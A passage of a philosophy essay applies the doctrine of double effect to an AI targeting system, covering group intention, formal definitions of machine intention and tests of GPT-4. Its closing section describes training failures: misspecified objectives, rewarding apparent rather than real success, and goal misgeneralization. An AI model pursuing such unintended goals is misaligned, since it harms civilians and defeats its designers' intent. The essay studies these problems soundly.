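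The pilots in the usual examples know what their raids are for, but real pilots may know much less. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes Merel Ekelhof's research on how an air force plans an F-16's attack on a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other staff plan the mission and approve the target before takeoff. The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the target, enters the coordinates and presses a switch, and a computer suggests the best moment. We could learn little from her intention about why the air force chose that base.

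Zohar still leaves pilots something to decide. He mentions repeated stories of Israeli pilots who held back their bombs at the last moment because they realised that the harm to civilians would be far greater than their briefing had suggested, and he credits them with moral courage. Those pilots noticed that the attack would cause too much harm, but a pilot would find it much harder to notice that the plan relied on that harm to achieve its aim.

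### What a group's intention could be

An army has no brain of its own, so anyone who accepts Zohar's proposal has to explain how an army can intend anything. The main accounts differ on where the intention lies.

Peter French thought that corporations were moral agents because they have an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of roles and responsibilities and a set of policies on how to decide (Courtenage, 2023, *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*). Suppose three directors vote to build a factory. One hopes to run it, another owes the mayor a favour, and the third wants the meeting to end. If the board followed its procedures and approved the factory because it would cut delivery costs, then cutting delivery costs is the company's reason, even if none of the directors cares about it.

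Christian List and Philip Pettit ask instead whether the group as a whole works like an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that an intentional agent needs states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that represent how it would like them to be (goals), and the ability to act on its goals in the light of its beliefs. In an army, intelligence reports might serve as beliefs and campaign plans as goals. A group can still be an agent even if its members disagree deeply about what it should do.

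Michael Bratman explains shared intention entirely in terms of what the individuals plan and know, without a group agent. On his account, two people share an intention to paint a house when each intends that they paint it together, each intends to do so through both their intentions and detailed plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. Their plans don't fit if one insists on red all over and the other on blue, but they can have different reasons for painting.

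Bratman's account therefore leads to the same verdict on the army in the radar example as the person-by-person view. Nobody in the example plans that "we" will silence the radar by killing the technicians, so the army doesn't plan it either. On the other two accounts, a group could have a purpose that none of its members has.

List argues that if we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property, just as we believe in gravity because physics needs it. Economists and scholars of international relations, he says, can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals. This is his reply to the many people who will say that "Microsoft intends to increase profits" is only a figure of speech, short for something about Microsoft's managers. A crowd of pedestrians doesn't pass this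 test, and neither do workers on strike, who coordinate and may share intentions in Bratman's sense but whose behaviour we can explain person by person. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, holding that organised groups arguably have a kind of free will, because they choose between alternatives and control what they do.

List's argument is persuasive about broad goals. Few people could explain an oil company's behaviour without mentioning profit. But the intention condition needs something more precise. The army's wish to silence the radar explains why it attacked that night, but it would explain Plan A equally well. To show that the army intended the technicians' deaths, we would have to show that those deaths had a place in its reasoning.

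### A committee that strikes against its members' judgement

A puzzle about voting gives the best reason to think that a group's reasoning can differ from its members'. Suppose a committee of three officers must decide whether to approve a strike. They all accept that the army should strike if and only if the target is lawful and the harm is proportionate, but they disagree about whether the strike meets these conditions.

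| Officer | Is the target lawful? | Is the harm proportionate? | So strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | No | No |
| Brandt | No | Yes | No |
| Cole | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officers vote on the strike itself, they reject it by two to one, but if they vote on the two premises and apply the rule they all accept, they approve it. The majority's judgements are therefore inconsistent, even though each officer's are consistent.

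List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem is not limited to a few cases. No method of combining views always gives a complete and consistent set of answers if it must work for any consistent opinions the members hold, count everyone equally, and use the same rule for every question.

The table shows why. If every officer counts equally and every statement is treated the same way, only the number of votes for a statement can determine whether the committee accepts it. If two votes out of three are enough, the committee accepts that the target is lawful, that the harm is proportionate and that it should not strike, which contradicts the officers' rule. If two votes are not enough, the committee cannot accept that the target is lawful. It still has to answer every question, so it must accept that the target is unlawful, which has only one vote. One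 vote is then enough to accept any statement, including "strike", so the committee strikes a target that it has declared unlawful.

A committee that wants to give consistent reasons for what it does must therefore relax one of these requirements. It might vote on each premise and accept the conclusion that follows. Its official view would then be that the army should strike, although two of the three officers disagree. If there were a third premise, such as that adequate precautions had been taken, each officer could doubt a different one. Every premise would then pass by two to one, and the committee would order a strike that all three officers thought wrong.

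Sceptics about group agency point out that members can predict such results. Ames thinks the strike would do too much harm. If he knows that the committee will go by the premises, he can pretend to think the target is unlawful in order to block the strike. The minutes then show a finding about the law that most of the officers don't believe, only because of Ames's private plan. This is a good reason not to trust minutes blindly, but it doesn't account for the case in which everyone votes honestly and the committee still reaches a view that most of its members reject.

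### A plan to use the deaths that no officer has

The same officers could also, as a group, end up with a plan that fails the intention condition, even though none of them individually has such a plan. Suppose they must choose between Plan A and Plan B, and agree to adopt Plan B if it is more likely to work and the advantage would be worth three more deaths. They must also record whether any advantage would come from killing the technicians.

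| Officer | Is Plan B more likely to work? | Would any advantage come from the technicians' deaths? | Would the advantage be worth the deaths? | So adopt Plan B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brandt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cole | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Brandt thinks the bigger strike would silence the radar by cutting its power cables, with the deaths as a side effect. Ames and Cole oppose the plan. So none of the three has decided to silence the radar by killing anyone. But if the committee decides by voting on the premises, it orders Plan B and records that the plan works better, that it does so because the technicians die, and that their deaths are worth it. An officer who gave the order for those reasons would be in the terror bomber's position, and on List and Pettit's account it is hard to see why the committee would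 not be.

(Ames might still sign the order out of respect for the procedure. He would then be helping with something he believes is a plan to use people's deaths, and the person-by-person view has plenty to say about that.)

In the radar example, no committee meets and the system does the comparing. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, a 2025 paper, describes AI systems as the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of a bureaucracy, which increase what the organisation can do by amplifying what its people can do, while all the responsibility stays with the people. One can accept that the responsibility stays with the people and still ask what the organisation was relying on. The information about the technicians shaped the army's choice, because the army would have hit only the radar if they had been sleeping elsewhere. If the same information had been in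 an intelligence report left unread in a cabinet, the army would have had it without acting on it.

If the army's intention depends on what led it to choose Plan B, the army fails the condition whether a staff officer or the system made the comparison. This gives the organisational view an advantage over the person-by-person and deployer views when a staff officer does the system's job.

French's account gives a less clear answer. The army followed its procedures in approving Plan B, which suggests that the strike was its own act. But it presumably also has a policy against attacking civilians, which the strike violated. One could say that the army intended the strike and broke its own rules, or that the strike was a failure of its procedures and didn't express its intention. The decision structure itself doesn't determine whether the procedures or the policy should take precedence.

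### What a company's documents show

A company that trains such a system leaves a lot of evidence about its aims. Courtenage says a collective can have beliefs and goals if it has a suitable structure of policies, mission statements, budgets and operational plans. He quotes the philosopher Kendy Hess, who thinks the structure of a corporate agent embodies "a logically coherent set of commitments about fact and value". Real companies aren't always so coherent, and their documents may point to different intentions.

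We can start looking for the company's intention in the written specification. If the company approved the formula through its normal procedures, the penalty of 0.02 per death is the company's choice, even if the engineer who proposed it had doubts. But we can't tell from the formula whether anyone at the company had noticed that some deaths could help the system achieve its goal.

A release decision can show more, because it comes after testing. Suppose one team at the company finds that the system sometimes picks plans that work only because civilians die. A release committee reads the team's test report and ships the system unchanged. By then the company has accepted that its system will use deaths as a means. Perhaps no single person both wrote the formula and understood the finding, so it helps to be able to speak of the company's intention. If the report never reached the committee,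 the company looks careless instead.

Incentives are harder to interpret. If the company pays its engineers for successful missions and gives them nothing for sparing civilians, then by List's test its real goal seems to be mission success, whatever its mission statement says. But people foresee many effects of an incentive without intending them. A delivery firm that pays its drivers by the parcel can expect more accidents but doesn't want them. Zohar cites Iris Marion Young's argument that one group can oppress another through the way society is organised, even if the group's members never intend to. An organisation's structure can cause harm in the same way, so the harm alone doesn't show that the organisation intended it.

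That leaves what the company says in public. Lawyers can easily draft a statement that the company never intends harm to civilians, so if an organisation's policies determine its intentions, any organisation can meet the intention condition by publishing such a statement.

Such statements are better evidence of an organisation's intention when it keeps to them even though doing so is expensive. Anthropic kept its last two limits on military use of Claude even when the government moved to exclude it as a supplier, and this is the main reason Amodei's statement of February 2026 is good evidence of the company's position. On French's account, it would also matter whether Anthropic's own rules allow its chief executive to commit the company, but not whether every employee agreed with him.

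The statement is much weaker evidence about a case like the radar strike, since it doesn't cover a reliable system for which civilian deaths are useful. A company could easily publish a rule that its systems must never prefer a plan because it kills civilians, and outsiders could then compare the rule with the formula. If the company learned that the formula broke the rule and left the formula unchanged, the rule would be very weak evidence of what the company intended.

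### One agent, two or none

In the radar example, the formula may come from a company and the intelligence from an army, so it is not obvious which organisation's intention to examine. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, accepts that in some cases no individual is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He argues that this responsibility gap might close, or at least become less serious, if we also held groups responsible, namely the armed forces, the companies that supply them, and the military-industrial complex they form together. If that works, these weapons would be permissible in more cases than their critics allow.

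Whether the complex as a whole is an agent matters more for double effect than for Taylor's purpose. Oimann lists Taylor among the philosophers who treat groups as "nonagential". The term seems to fit the complex better than the armies and companies in it. A group that isn't an agent might still share responsibility for a harm, as a crowd might for trampling someone, but it couldn't intend the harm, because it has no beliefs or goals of its own.

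List's conditions suggest that an army and its supplier are normally two agents, since they have different leaders, budgets and goals. The company wants to sell systems that work, while the army wants the radar silenced. Either can end the arrangement, and Anthropic and its customer ended up in court. The contract may give them a shared intention in Bratman's sense, since each plans to do its part and knows that the other will. But their shared plan is to provide the army with a targeting system, and it doesn't include any particular strike.

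The case for treating the company and the army as a single agent gets stronger the more closely they work together. Oimann points out that autonomous weapons blur the line between developers and users, because some critical decisions about targets happen during development. Suppose a joint targeting unit has its own budget and its own procedure for approving plans, and the company's engineers adjust the formula after every mission. That unit could well be a group agent even though the company and the army are still separate. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* considers groups whose members include AI systems as well as people. For the targeting unit, the question would be whether the system takes part in deliberation or is only a tool.

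At the other extreme, a chain of subcontractors may have no common procedure. One firm supplies the maps, another labels the images, a third writes the formula, and none of them knows what the others are doing. In that case, there is probably no agent beyond the separate firms.

If the company and the army are two agents, the radar strike is easier to judge. The company supplied a general formula and knew nothing of the technicians, so it meets the intention condition unless it had learned from testing that the system uses deaths in this way. The army ran the formula on its own data and chose the block because of the result, so if either organisation intended the deaths, it was the army.

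Taylor has since become more doubtful about collective solutions. In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Taylor finds that existing models of collective responsibility either don't apply to harm caused by AI or don't remove the problems that people associate with having nobody to hold responsible. For example, victims may want someone to punish, and it is unclear what it would mean to punish an army.

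Pettit is more optimistic in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, arguing that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are "conversable", which roughly means that we can ask for their reasons and expect an answer. An army is conversable too. The commander could tell the technicians' families only that the plan ranked first, but the army could investigate, compare the two plans and admit that it hit the block because the people inside could repair the radar. The army may be the only party that could give the families the whole reason.

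### Individuals who hide behind the group

A commander might welcome this result, because if the army intended the deaths, she could say that she only carried out its decision. McMahan attacks a version of this idea held by Christopher Kutz, who argues that a soldier who kills in an unjust war wrongs his victims but may still have a "political permission" to use violence as a member of his group. McMahan calls this moral alchemy. He asks how people could gain a permission to kill the innocent simply by organising themselves politically, when none of them would have it alone. A group's goals can be political and still be evil, as when a government sets out to destroy a people. He also points out that nobody reasons this way about domestic groups. A club's votes may bind its members, but if the club votes for something seriously wrong, a member has to refuse.

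Zohar's dual perspective avoids the objection, provided that the group's intention can only count against an act. A strike would then have to meet the intention condition for both the people who carry it out and the organisation. An army with a bad plan would fail the condition even if its commander's intention were innocent, and a commander who shared the plan would fail it too. Oimann similarly says that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide up, so an individual's share doesn't shrink because more people are involved.

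The remaining difficulty is that the intention condition, as McMahan understands it, guides someone who is about to choose. In the radar example, the commander can examine her own plan but not the army's. If we call the strike impermissible because of what the army intends, we seem to be criticising her for something she couldn't have known, much as Bazargan-Forward's theory seems to criticise the pilot for the captain's secret wish.

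One solution is to direct the criticism at the people who run the army's procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a growing interest in forward-looking collective responsibility, which doesn't focus on whether a group has already caused harm. For the army, the question would be what it ought to change. An army can examine its own intentions only through its staff, so somebody must have the job of asking, before each strike, whether the plan at the top of the list got there because civilians would die. In the radar example nobody has that job, although the army already has everything needed to do it.

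## Whether the system itself can have an intention

In the radar example, only the targeting system compared Plan A with Plan B. A staff officer who had made that comparison and recommended Plan B because it kills the technicians would have failed the intention condition. One could apply double effect to the system in the same way if a machine can have intentions.

People who deny that an autonomous system can have an intention usually think that intending something requires a mind. Those who say it can usually mean only a functional intention, which an observer ascribes to the system based on how its choices depend on outcomes, without claiming that the system is conscious.

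### The sociopathic soldier

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend the view that the system cannot have an intention. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), they thought existing objections depended too much on shortcomings in the technology.

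Their first objection is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules. Someone deciding whether an attack would be excessive has to notice and weigh what matters in the situation, and on this view no list of instructions could do that for her.

The second objection would apply even to a machine that got every decision right. A soldier can do what he has reason to do without acting for that reason. On Donald Davidson's account, acting for a reason requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On Scanlon's, it requires something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of the act. Purves and colleagues think that an AI system has neither, so it can't attack a soldier *because* he is a threat, even if it attacks only soldiers who are threats.

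Purves and colleagues explain why this matters with two imaginary soldiers in a just war. One hates the enemy's ethnic group and enlisted for the chance to kill its members. The other is a sociopath who isn't cruel but doesn't see harm to other people as a reason against anything. Both kill only legitimate targets. Purves and colleagues think that we would still be uneasy about sending either of them, and that an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath. Some sociopaths will get into any army, but Purves and colleagues distinguish foreseeing this from adopting a policy of sending large numbers of them to fight.

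They describe this as a strong reason against using the weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh, for instance if the weapons made far fewer moral mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the odd implication that their objection applies to a land mine that can tell soldiers from civilians, because it would choose its victims without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine that kills whoever steps on it. They answer that the smarter mine is better at sparing civilians, which also counts and may well count for more.

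*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that, because real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, it is better to send a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Preferring human soldiers only because of their reasons makes sense if the soldiers are ideal. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, also complains that critics compare machines with an idealised human. But his main reply, like Robillard's, is that autonomous weapons don't decide anything. They carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so the reasons that matter are those people's.

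This reply has the same limit as Robillard's, since nobody who wrote or used the formula had a reason that concerned the technicians.

Denying that the machine has intentions also creates a problem for double effect. Mangan's version of the doctrine requires the agent to intend the good effect and not the bad one. A machine without intentions fails the first requirement on every strike and never violates the second. If we treat the machine as the agent, Plan A and Plan B therefore get the same verdict, whichever requirement we stress.

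Comparing the system to a sociopath doesn't distinguish the plans either, because the system has no better reasons when it hits only the radar than when it hits the block as well. Purves and colleagues give a reason not to deploy the system at all. McMahan would probably find even that reason weak, since he would let a commander send a pilot with a terrorist's motives on a justified raid.

### Agency without duties

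The philosopher Linda Eggert agrees that current systems can't grasp the moral side of what they do, but she doesn't conclude that they are just tools. She assumes for the sake of argument that a system's agency is its own. On that assumption, the system acts with considerable independence from people but has no duties, which she calls "agency without duties".

This causes trouble for the usual account of rights, on which someone violates a right by breaching a duty. If a system kills a civilian and no human breached a duty in bringing that about, it is hard to explain how anybody violated her rights. Yet her death doesn't seem to be just bad luck, like a death in a landslide.

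One could give up the assumption that only someone with duties can violate a right. Judith Jarvis Thomson once defended a view of this kind, but McMahan objected that a falling boulder would then violate the rights of the person it hits. Alternatively, engineers could program systems to act as if they had duties. Eggert finds this unsatisfying because she thinks a moral agent has to recognise moral considerations, reason about how they conflict, and want to get the answer right. She compares letting a machine make such decisions to appointing a psychopath as a judge.

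Eggert also sees a problem for principles like double effect. Most people think it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five others. Part of the reason seems to be that the person who pushes treats the man as a means. If only a human agent can commit that kind of wrong, it is absent when a robot pushes him, so an act that is forbidden to every person could become permissible once someone delegates it to a machine. Eggert calls this the problem of "perverting permissibility".

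She suggests that "autonomising" a harm might be a separate category from doing harm and allowing it. It would have the moral weight of doing harm, but we would still distinguish between what we do and what happens, as we do when someone merely allows a harm.

If Eggert is right, double effect needs a new version for such cases. The existing doctrine applies to acts whose plan the agent knows. The commander in the radar example knows only what she is handing over to the system and within what limits, so we would have to judge her decision to hand it over. Eggert doesn't work out what would count as intending harm in that decision, so the category is mainly a name for the problem.

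### A definition that needs no mind

People who think a machine can have intentions usually start from what intentions do. Bennett tried to find out what a bomber intends by asking how he would have acted if he had expected something different, and we can ask the same about a computer program. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) makes this idea precise. To apply its definition, we need to know what an agent could have done, what it expected each option to cause, and how it valued the results, all of which we know about the targeting system.

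The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been settled anyway. More exactly, an agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if there is a set *O′*, which includes *O*, such that:

1. for some alternative *a′*, EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with everything in *O′* fixed as *a* would leave it), where EU is expected utility; and
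2. no smaller part of *O′* is enough to make this true.

We also have to choose a "reference set" of alternatives to compare with *a*. In the radar example, the system's score can serve as expected utility, and the obvious alternative to Plan B is Plan A. Plan B scores 0.80, so we ask what we would have to guarantee for Plan A to score as much. Suppose that any one of the three technicians could repair the radar alone.

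| What is guaranteed under Plan A | p | d | Plan A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 2 | 0.66 |
| Both bystanders die | 0.70 | 2 | 0.66 |
| One technician dies | 0.70 | 3 | 0.64 |
| All three technicians die | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 |

If the technicians were going to die anyway, Plan A would be as good as Plan B under the system's formula. So the system intends the technicians' deaths but not the bystanders'.

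The larger set *O′* matters because guaranteeing one technician's death would not make Plan A any better. Without *O′*, we would have to conclude that the system didn't intend any of the three deaths individually. In a similar example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if either of them were sure to die, but he obviously intends to kill both. The second clause excludes the bystanders' deaths because, although guaranteeing all five deaths would raise Plan A to 0.80, guaranteeing only the technicians' deaths would do the same.

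The definition also distinguishes Plan B from Plan C, which destroys the radar's backup generator and kills three passers-by. If we guarantee these deaths under Plan A, its score drops to 0.60, so the system would not intend them. If we guarantee the loss of the generator instead, its score rises to 0.86, so the system would intend that loss.

The bystanders die under both plans, so comparing Plan B with Plan A could never show that the system intended their deaths. We can instead compare Plan B with no attack, assuming that the radar would then keep working. Without an attack, guaranteeing the technicians' deaths alone gives a score of −0.06, and guaranteeing the damage to the radar alone gives 0.70. Guaranteeing both gives 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, which is higher than Plan B's score, so the system intends both. Adding the bystanders' deaths would only lower the score, so they never belong to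 the smallest set.

### Death or a day off work

The verdict on the technicians depends on how we describe what happens to them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a variant of the trolley problem in which a side track loops back to the main one. Someone who diverts the trolley saves five people only because it hits a man on the loop and stops. People usually think this is less permissible than diverting it onto an ordinary side track. If the causal model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If the model has a variable only for the death, she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention is "very much model dependent".

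The problem of closeness arises again in the radar example. Suppose the model represents the technicians' being unable to work separately from their being dead. Plan A scores 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86 if we guarantee only that they can't work, and 0.60 if we guarantee only that they die while somehow remaining able to work. So the system intends to stop them from working but not to kill them.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable for the hit and the death is appropriate if the agent can't even imagine the hit without the death. This rule is sensible for a person, and we can apply it to a machine by looking up which variables it uses. But the machine's designers chose those variables, perhaps for convenience, and it would be strange if a programmer could make a killing unintentional by adding a variable. Quinn's version of double effect avoids this problem because it objects to the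 system's functional intention whether the model uses one variable or two.

### Inferring an intention from behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in another part of the 2018 definition. According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends a particular result only if it also thinks that no other possible result would be better. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommendation system that chooses videos to keep somebody watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching and is the best result for the system. The 2018 definition implies that the system intends the user to keep watching when the user is asleep, which it can't influence, but not when its videos are the reason the user keeps watching.

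Their own definition drops the requirement that the intended outcome be the best one. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good as the one it chose, were that other action guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Guaranteeing any smaller set of outcomes or circumstances must not be enough to make the other action as good. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend only what it believes its choice causes. The definition covers means as well as ends, so a robot that has to grind beans to make coffee intends to grind them.

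The clause about circumstances gives a strange result in the radar example. Suppose that on 70 nights in 100 the radar would stay silent even with the technicians alive, on 20 it would stay silent only if they were dead, and on 10 it would come back on regardless. Guaranteeing their deaths under Plan A on just those 20 nights raises its score to 0.90 − 0.02 × 2.6 = 0.848, which is already more than Plan B's. Guaranteeing them on the other 80 nights adds nothing to the score, so under this definition the system intends the deaths only on nights when they turn out to matter. But a terror bomber still intends his victims' deaths even if the government was about to surrender anyway. A model that contains only the averages is better for double effect, since the system chooses its plan on the averages.

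Ward and colleagues also have a version for systems whose goals nobody knows, which could include any trained system, because training can produce goals that differ from the written ones. An observer makes the outcome certain and checks whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always does what is best by its own standard, however the observer changes the situation, and keeps its original choice only when that choice is strictly better. The second assumption matters for the radar because Plans A and B both score exactly 0.80 once the technicians' deaths are certain. A system that breaks ties in favour of Plan B would then seem not to have intended anything. Giving Plan B a small disadvantage, such as needing another bomb, would be enough to reveal the intention.

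The researchers tried this on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. When a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin, so its first answer was apparently intended to get him help. In another test, they told it to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned bananas and kept hinting if the user had mentioned apples.

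A third test shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but it refused when the user said he already knew how to make it. By the definition, the model had intended to teach him. But the added sentence also named the explosive. That may have made the model recognise what it was translating, in which case it had not intended to teach him, or put more weight on avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues couldn't tell which. This problem wouldn't arise with the targeting system, because an engineer could set the technicians' deaths as certain in its data without changing anything else.

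The behavioural version is also broad. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it can be used to ascribe intentions to any system that adapts when its surroundings change, though they consider this more appropriate the more the system resembles a rational agent. A thermostat, for example, intends a warm room in this sense because it turns the heating off once the room is warm.

### A formal version of the doctrine

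In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord wrote the doctrine in a formal logic that represents what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do, so that a program could check an act against it. Their version has four conditions close to Mangan's, with proportionality defined as a net benefit above a set threshold. They left a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to do the act at all, for later because it was too difficult to formalise.

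The program checks the intention of the agent performing the act, which for a delegated system is the machine. The formula does not include the designers' or the commander's intentions. But in the simulations the machine's intention came from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, who put in an obligation to save two people from a runaway trolley. A rule of the logic then turned the obligation into an intention to save them.

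They simulated two cases in which a trolley threatens two people. In one, switching the trolley to another track kills a man there. In the other, pushing a man in front of the trolley stops it and kills him. The program approved the switch and rejected the push. Both acts satisfied the condition about intention, because the machine intended only to save the two people. The push failed only because the man's death was a means of saving them.

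To decide what counts as a means, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people harmed and checks whether the good effect still follows. Without the man on the other track, switching still saves the two people, so his death is a side effect. But without the man who is pushed, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means.

This method gives the wrong answer for the radar strike. We have to treat Plan B as certain to work, since this version of the logic can't handle probabilities. If we delete the technicians, nobody can repair the radar and it stays silent, so the program would treat their deaths as a side effect and allow Plan B if its net benefit was large enough. Unlike the man in front of the trolley, who is useful because he is there, the technicians are in the way. Quinn counted both removing and exploiting people as direct agency, although he thought exploiting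 them was worse. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect". The 2018 definition does better here because it keeps the technicians in the model and fixes only whether they die.

The two approaches also disagree about where intentions come from. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive them from what an agent expects and values. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think this isn't always possible, because someone can value winning a million dollars without intending to win it. They imagine two self-driving cars, each of which has to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, and only the other complies with double effect. A checker needs direct access to the cars' intentions to tell them apart. That is impossible if the system is a black box, and asking the system means trusting it to answer honestly.

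### What language models add

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats what language models report about themselves as weak evidence of their mental states. If an army built its targeting system on a language model, the commander could ask why it chose Plan B and get a fluent answer, but by this standard the answer would be weak evidence of an intention. The textbook distinguishes a model's behaviour from its internal representations and mechanisms, and warns against ascribing too few mental states as well as too many. It also finds little evidence so far about what changes when developers give a model memory, tools and the ability to act, as they would for a targeting system.

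According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality and agency that people sometimes ascribe to them. "Intentionality" here partly means being about something, which is different from having a purpose. One argument is that a model's words really are about things because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. The overview points out that even if this is true, it doesn't show that the model uses the mapping intentionally.

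These findings don't count against functional intention, which doesn't require a mind. They do suggest that changing the facts and seeing whether the ranking changes is a better way to find out what role the deaths play than asking the model, although the explosives case shows how easily a change of wording can alter more than one fact. The findings are more of a problem for the view that a model *adopts* a plan as a staff officer does.

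### A plan's structure or an attitude to the victim

The 2018 and 2024 definitions test whether a choice depends on what the deaths contribute. Whether passing that test is enough for double effect depends on why intending harm is especially wrong.

Some people think the wrong lies in an attitude to the victim. Quinn objected that the terror bomber presumes that his victims are available for his purposes, and it is hard to see how a formula could presume anything. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins find the disrespect in the people who use the machine. They argue that artificial agents can't understand the value of a human life, so using them to kill disrespects those they target. This view explains why a thermostat can't wrong anybody, but Skerker and colleagues' objection applies equally to enemy soldiers and technicians, so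 it isn't specific to Plan B.

Others think the wrong lies in the plan. Double effect ignores the terror bomber's feelings, so he fails its test whether he regrets the deaths or enjoys them. What matters is the role the deaths play in his reasoning, and the technicians' deaths play the same role in the system's ranking. Even the condition that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord couldn't formalise has a functional counterpart. If nobody had been able to repair the radar, Plan A would have scored 0.86, so by its own formula the system would do better in a world where its plan didn't depend on the technicians' deaths.

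Ordinary opinion doesn't settle the matter. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which found that people judged a human and a robot differently in the same dilemma. That could mean that attitudes matter, or only that people aren't used to robots.

Suppose that, instead of using the formula, the army drew lots among the plans within the commander's limits and happened to draw Plan B. The technicians would die in the same way, and the radar would stay silent because they were dead. But their skill would have played no part in the choice, and repair crews elsewhere would be in no more danger than shopkeepers. Under the formula, knowing how to repair a radar makes a civilian more likely to be killed. It counts in favour of structure that the technicians seem to have a complaint against the formula that they wouldn't have against the lottery, although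 neither has any attitude to them.

A defender of the attitude view could answer that the complaint is against whoever chose the formula. That seems right, because a complaint needs somebody to answer it. On McMahan's account, the intention condition constrains a choice, and it can constrain the system's choice only if a person writes it into the formula. So the structural view doesn't make the system a wrongdoer either. The two views disagree about the commander who approves Plan B without knowing why it ranked first. If the wrong lies in the plan's structure, she carries out a plan that double effect prohibits, and her ignorance is at most an excuse. If it lies in an attitude to the victims, the intention condition gives no reason to object to the strike, because nobody involved has that attitude.

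## The objective that was written and the goal that was learned

The last section's test for functional intention was easy to apply to the targeting system because anyone could read its formula. Designers who train a system can't look up its rule in this way. They use a formula to score the system's choices in a long series of practice missions, and training software adjusts the system so that it makes high-scoring choices more often. The finished system is a large set of numbers that turns information about a site into a choice of plan, and the scoring formula may not appear anywhere in it.

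Four things can then differ. The designers want something, such as a system that silences radars and spares civilians when it can. They try to put that wish into a formula, the specified objective. Training produces a learned goal, which is what the system's choices in fact favour. The commander gives an instruction for a particular job, such as silencing this radar for a day with no more than five expected civilian deaths. Until now the specified objective and the learned goal have been the same, because the system ran the formula.

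### How training pulls them apart

Sometimes the formula is wrong from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification: the training objective doesn't accurately capture what people intend or value, so a system that pursues it does harm. The formula with a weight of 0.02 is arguably an example. If its designers would have been horrified to learn that their system favours plans that kill useful people, they left out something they cared about. Similarly, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), people who train language models by rating their answers may reward apparent correctness instead of real success, and over a long task even a small difference between the two can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

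A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good formula. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for a model that behaves as though it were pursuing an unintended goal, despite receiving correct feedback throughout training. The model must also keep its abilities, so a delivery robot that walks steadily to the wrong house may qualify, but one that falls over on ice does not. The definition doesn't require the model to have a desire, or even an internal representation of the goal, so people who ascribe only functional intentions to machines can accept it.

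In an early experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained a program to play the computer game CoinRun by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as competently as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the program had learned to go right. It did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

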